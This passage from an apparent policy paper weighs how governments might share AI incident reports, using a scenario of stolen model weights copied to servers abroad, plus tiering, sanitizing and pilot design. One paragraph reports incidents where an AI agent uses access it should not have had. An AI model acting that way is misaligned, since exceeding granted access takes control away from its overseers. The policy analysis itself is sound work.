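Under the allied pool, Canada acts quickly, but the other three servers stay online. If the number of copies doubled every day, those three would become 384 within a week. American officials could call officials in Brasília and Nairobi, since the United States supplied the report and can share it freely. But someone would have to think of doing so during a crisis, and Japan would need American permission to make the same call.

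A warning sent through the universal body reaches every member, but the Americans leave out the server locations because the least trusted member might warn the thieves. Officials in Nairobi may spend the day protecting Kenyan banks without knowing that a copy of the model is running across town. The short warning would probably leak within hours. The thieves would then learn that the company had noticed, and other criminals might be encouraged to look for copies.

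In the tiered arrangement, each government receives only the location of its own server. A leak in Nairobi would expose one server, while a leak from the allied pool could expose all four. Large hosting companies could also receive digital fingerprints of the stolen files to search for more copies. The thieves could defeat that search by altering the files slightly, so as few people as possible should receive the fingerprints.

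Whoever seizes a server also gets the model on it. If the US government told the Chinese government where the copy in China was, it might give Chinese developers one of the most advanced American models. The same risk exists in Brazil and Kenya, but American officials would probably accept it there. In China, they could instead ask the hosting company to delete the files without explaining what they were, or say nothing and hope nobody looked. So the copy in China might survive under all three arrangements, even though alliances aren't supposed to matter under the tiered one.

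If somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, no arrangement could get them back. Locations would then matter much less, and the most useful document would be the short warning about what the model can do. The allied pool is the only arrangement that would not have sent that warning to most of the world.

### Who assigns the tiers

Someone has to read the whole report before deciding which parts each of the other members may see. If the government that supplies the report decides, as under originator control, American officials would make most of the choices. They could easily send allies more than the threat justified and other governments less. The system would then be an allied pool that also sent out public notices.

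International staff could instead decide which members receive which details. They would have less reason to favour allies, but they would need to see the dangerous details, and the United States might then leave those out of its reports. As a compromise, the supplier could withhold working attack code and intelligence sources, and the staff would decide everything else using published criteria.

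A country that is wrongly denied a report cannot appeal, because it doesn't know the report exists. The arrangement could address this by disclosing, perhaps after 90 days, which governments received each report and on what grounds. Brazil, for example, would then find out if officials had overlooked a server in São Paulo, and could demand a better procedure. The delay would have to be longer if the list might expose a source.

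### Whether outer members would accept their place

Governments have accepted unequal treaties before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids the other members to build nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined, partly in return for access to civil nuclear technology. India has never joined and objects that the treaty discriminates. Members also complain that the five have been slow to disarm.

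Tiers based on what an incident threatens should cause less resentment than permanent ranks. In the stolen-weights example, Kenya would learn a server location that Japan would not, but in another incident the positions might be reversed. Outer members would also accept their place more easily if they knew in advance which answers would entitle them to more detail.

The group that learns how the thieves got in would change much less, since few countries have frontier developers. Most governments in the Global South could do little with that information, but some would still resent having no say over who gets it. They could vote on the criteria for access without seeing every file. They would also need people who can act on a warning, and the Athens participants recommended that international institutions pay to train them. Without that training, a warning that contains a server address might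 go unread.

### Whether sanitizing leaves anything useful

Readers need different details from an incident report, depending on what they have to do. After a break-in, a Kenyan police officer needs the address of the server, while a security engineer at another AI company needs the method. Neither needs the other's detail, so removing it does little harm, and several short versions of a report can be more useful than a single cautious one.

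Reports of behavioural failures are harder to sanitize. Krell points out that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is often no software patch to issue and no fixed signature to look for. The useful part of the report may be the steps the agent took, which could also help someone provoke the behaviour deliberately. AISI avoided this problem in its account of the July incident, but a ministry with two days and no specialists might delete too much.

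A trial could measure how much useful detail sanitizing removes. Engineers would try to find the fault in a test system using either the full or the sanitized report of the same past incident. If 18 of 20 succeeded with the full report and 15 of 20 with the sanitized one, the wider circulation would probably be worth the loss. If only three succeeded with the sanitized version, the outer members would be learning little more than that the incident had happened.

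### Whether a pilot would fix the rules

A small group can test reporting forms and secure channels faster than 193 governments can agree on them. It will also choose the categories, which are hard to change once thousands of reports use them. If the founders recorded only security breaches, the form would have no category for the dangerous translations into Tigrinya. A country that joined two years later could ask for one, but nobody would have counted the earlier cases.

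A pilot among insiders doesn't always have this effect. The health ministers' outbreak-detection system spread beyond its founders, but it mostly searched public news, so newcomers did not have to accept the founders' judgments about who could be trusted with secrets.

An AI pilot could include a few countries that differ from the founders, such as Kenya and Brazil. They would need the same access to the pilot as everyone else, as Accascina recommends for SAFE, including a chance to submit their own incidents and see whether the form fits them. The founders could also agree that the categories will expire after a year unless the wider membership approves them. Countries that joined later could then change the categories before the old reports became a reason to keep them.
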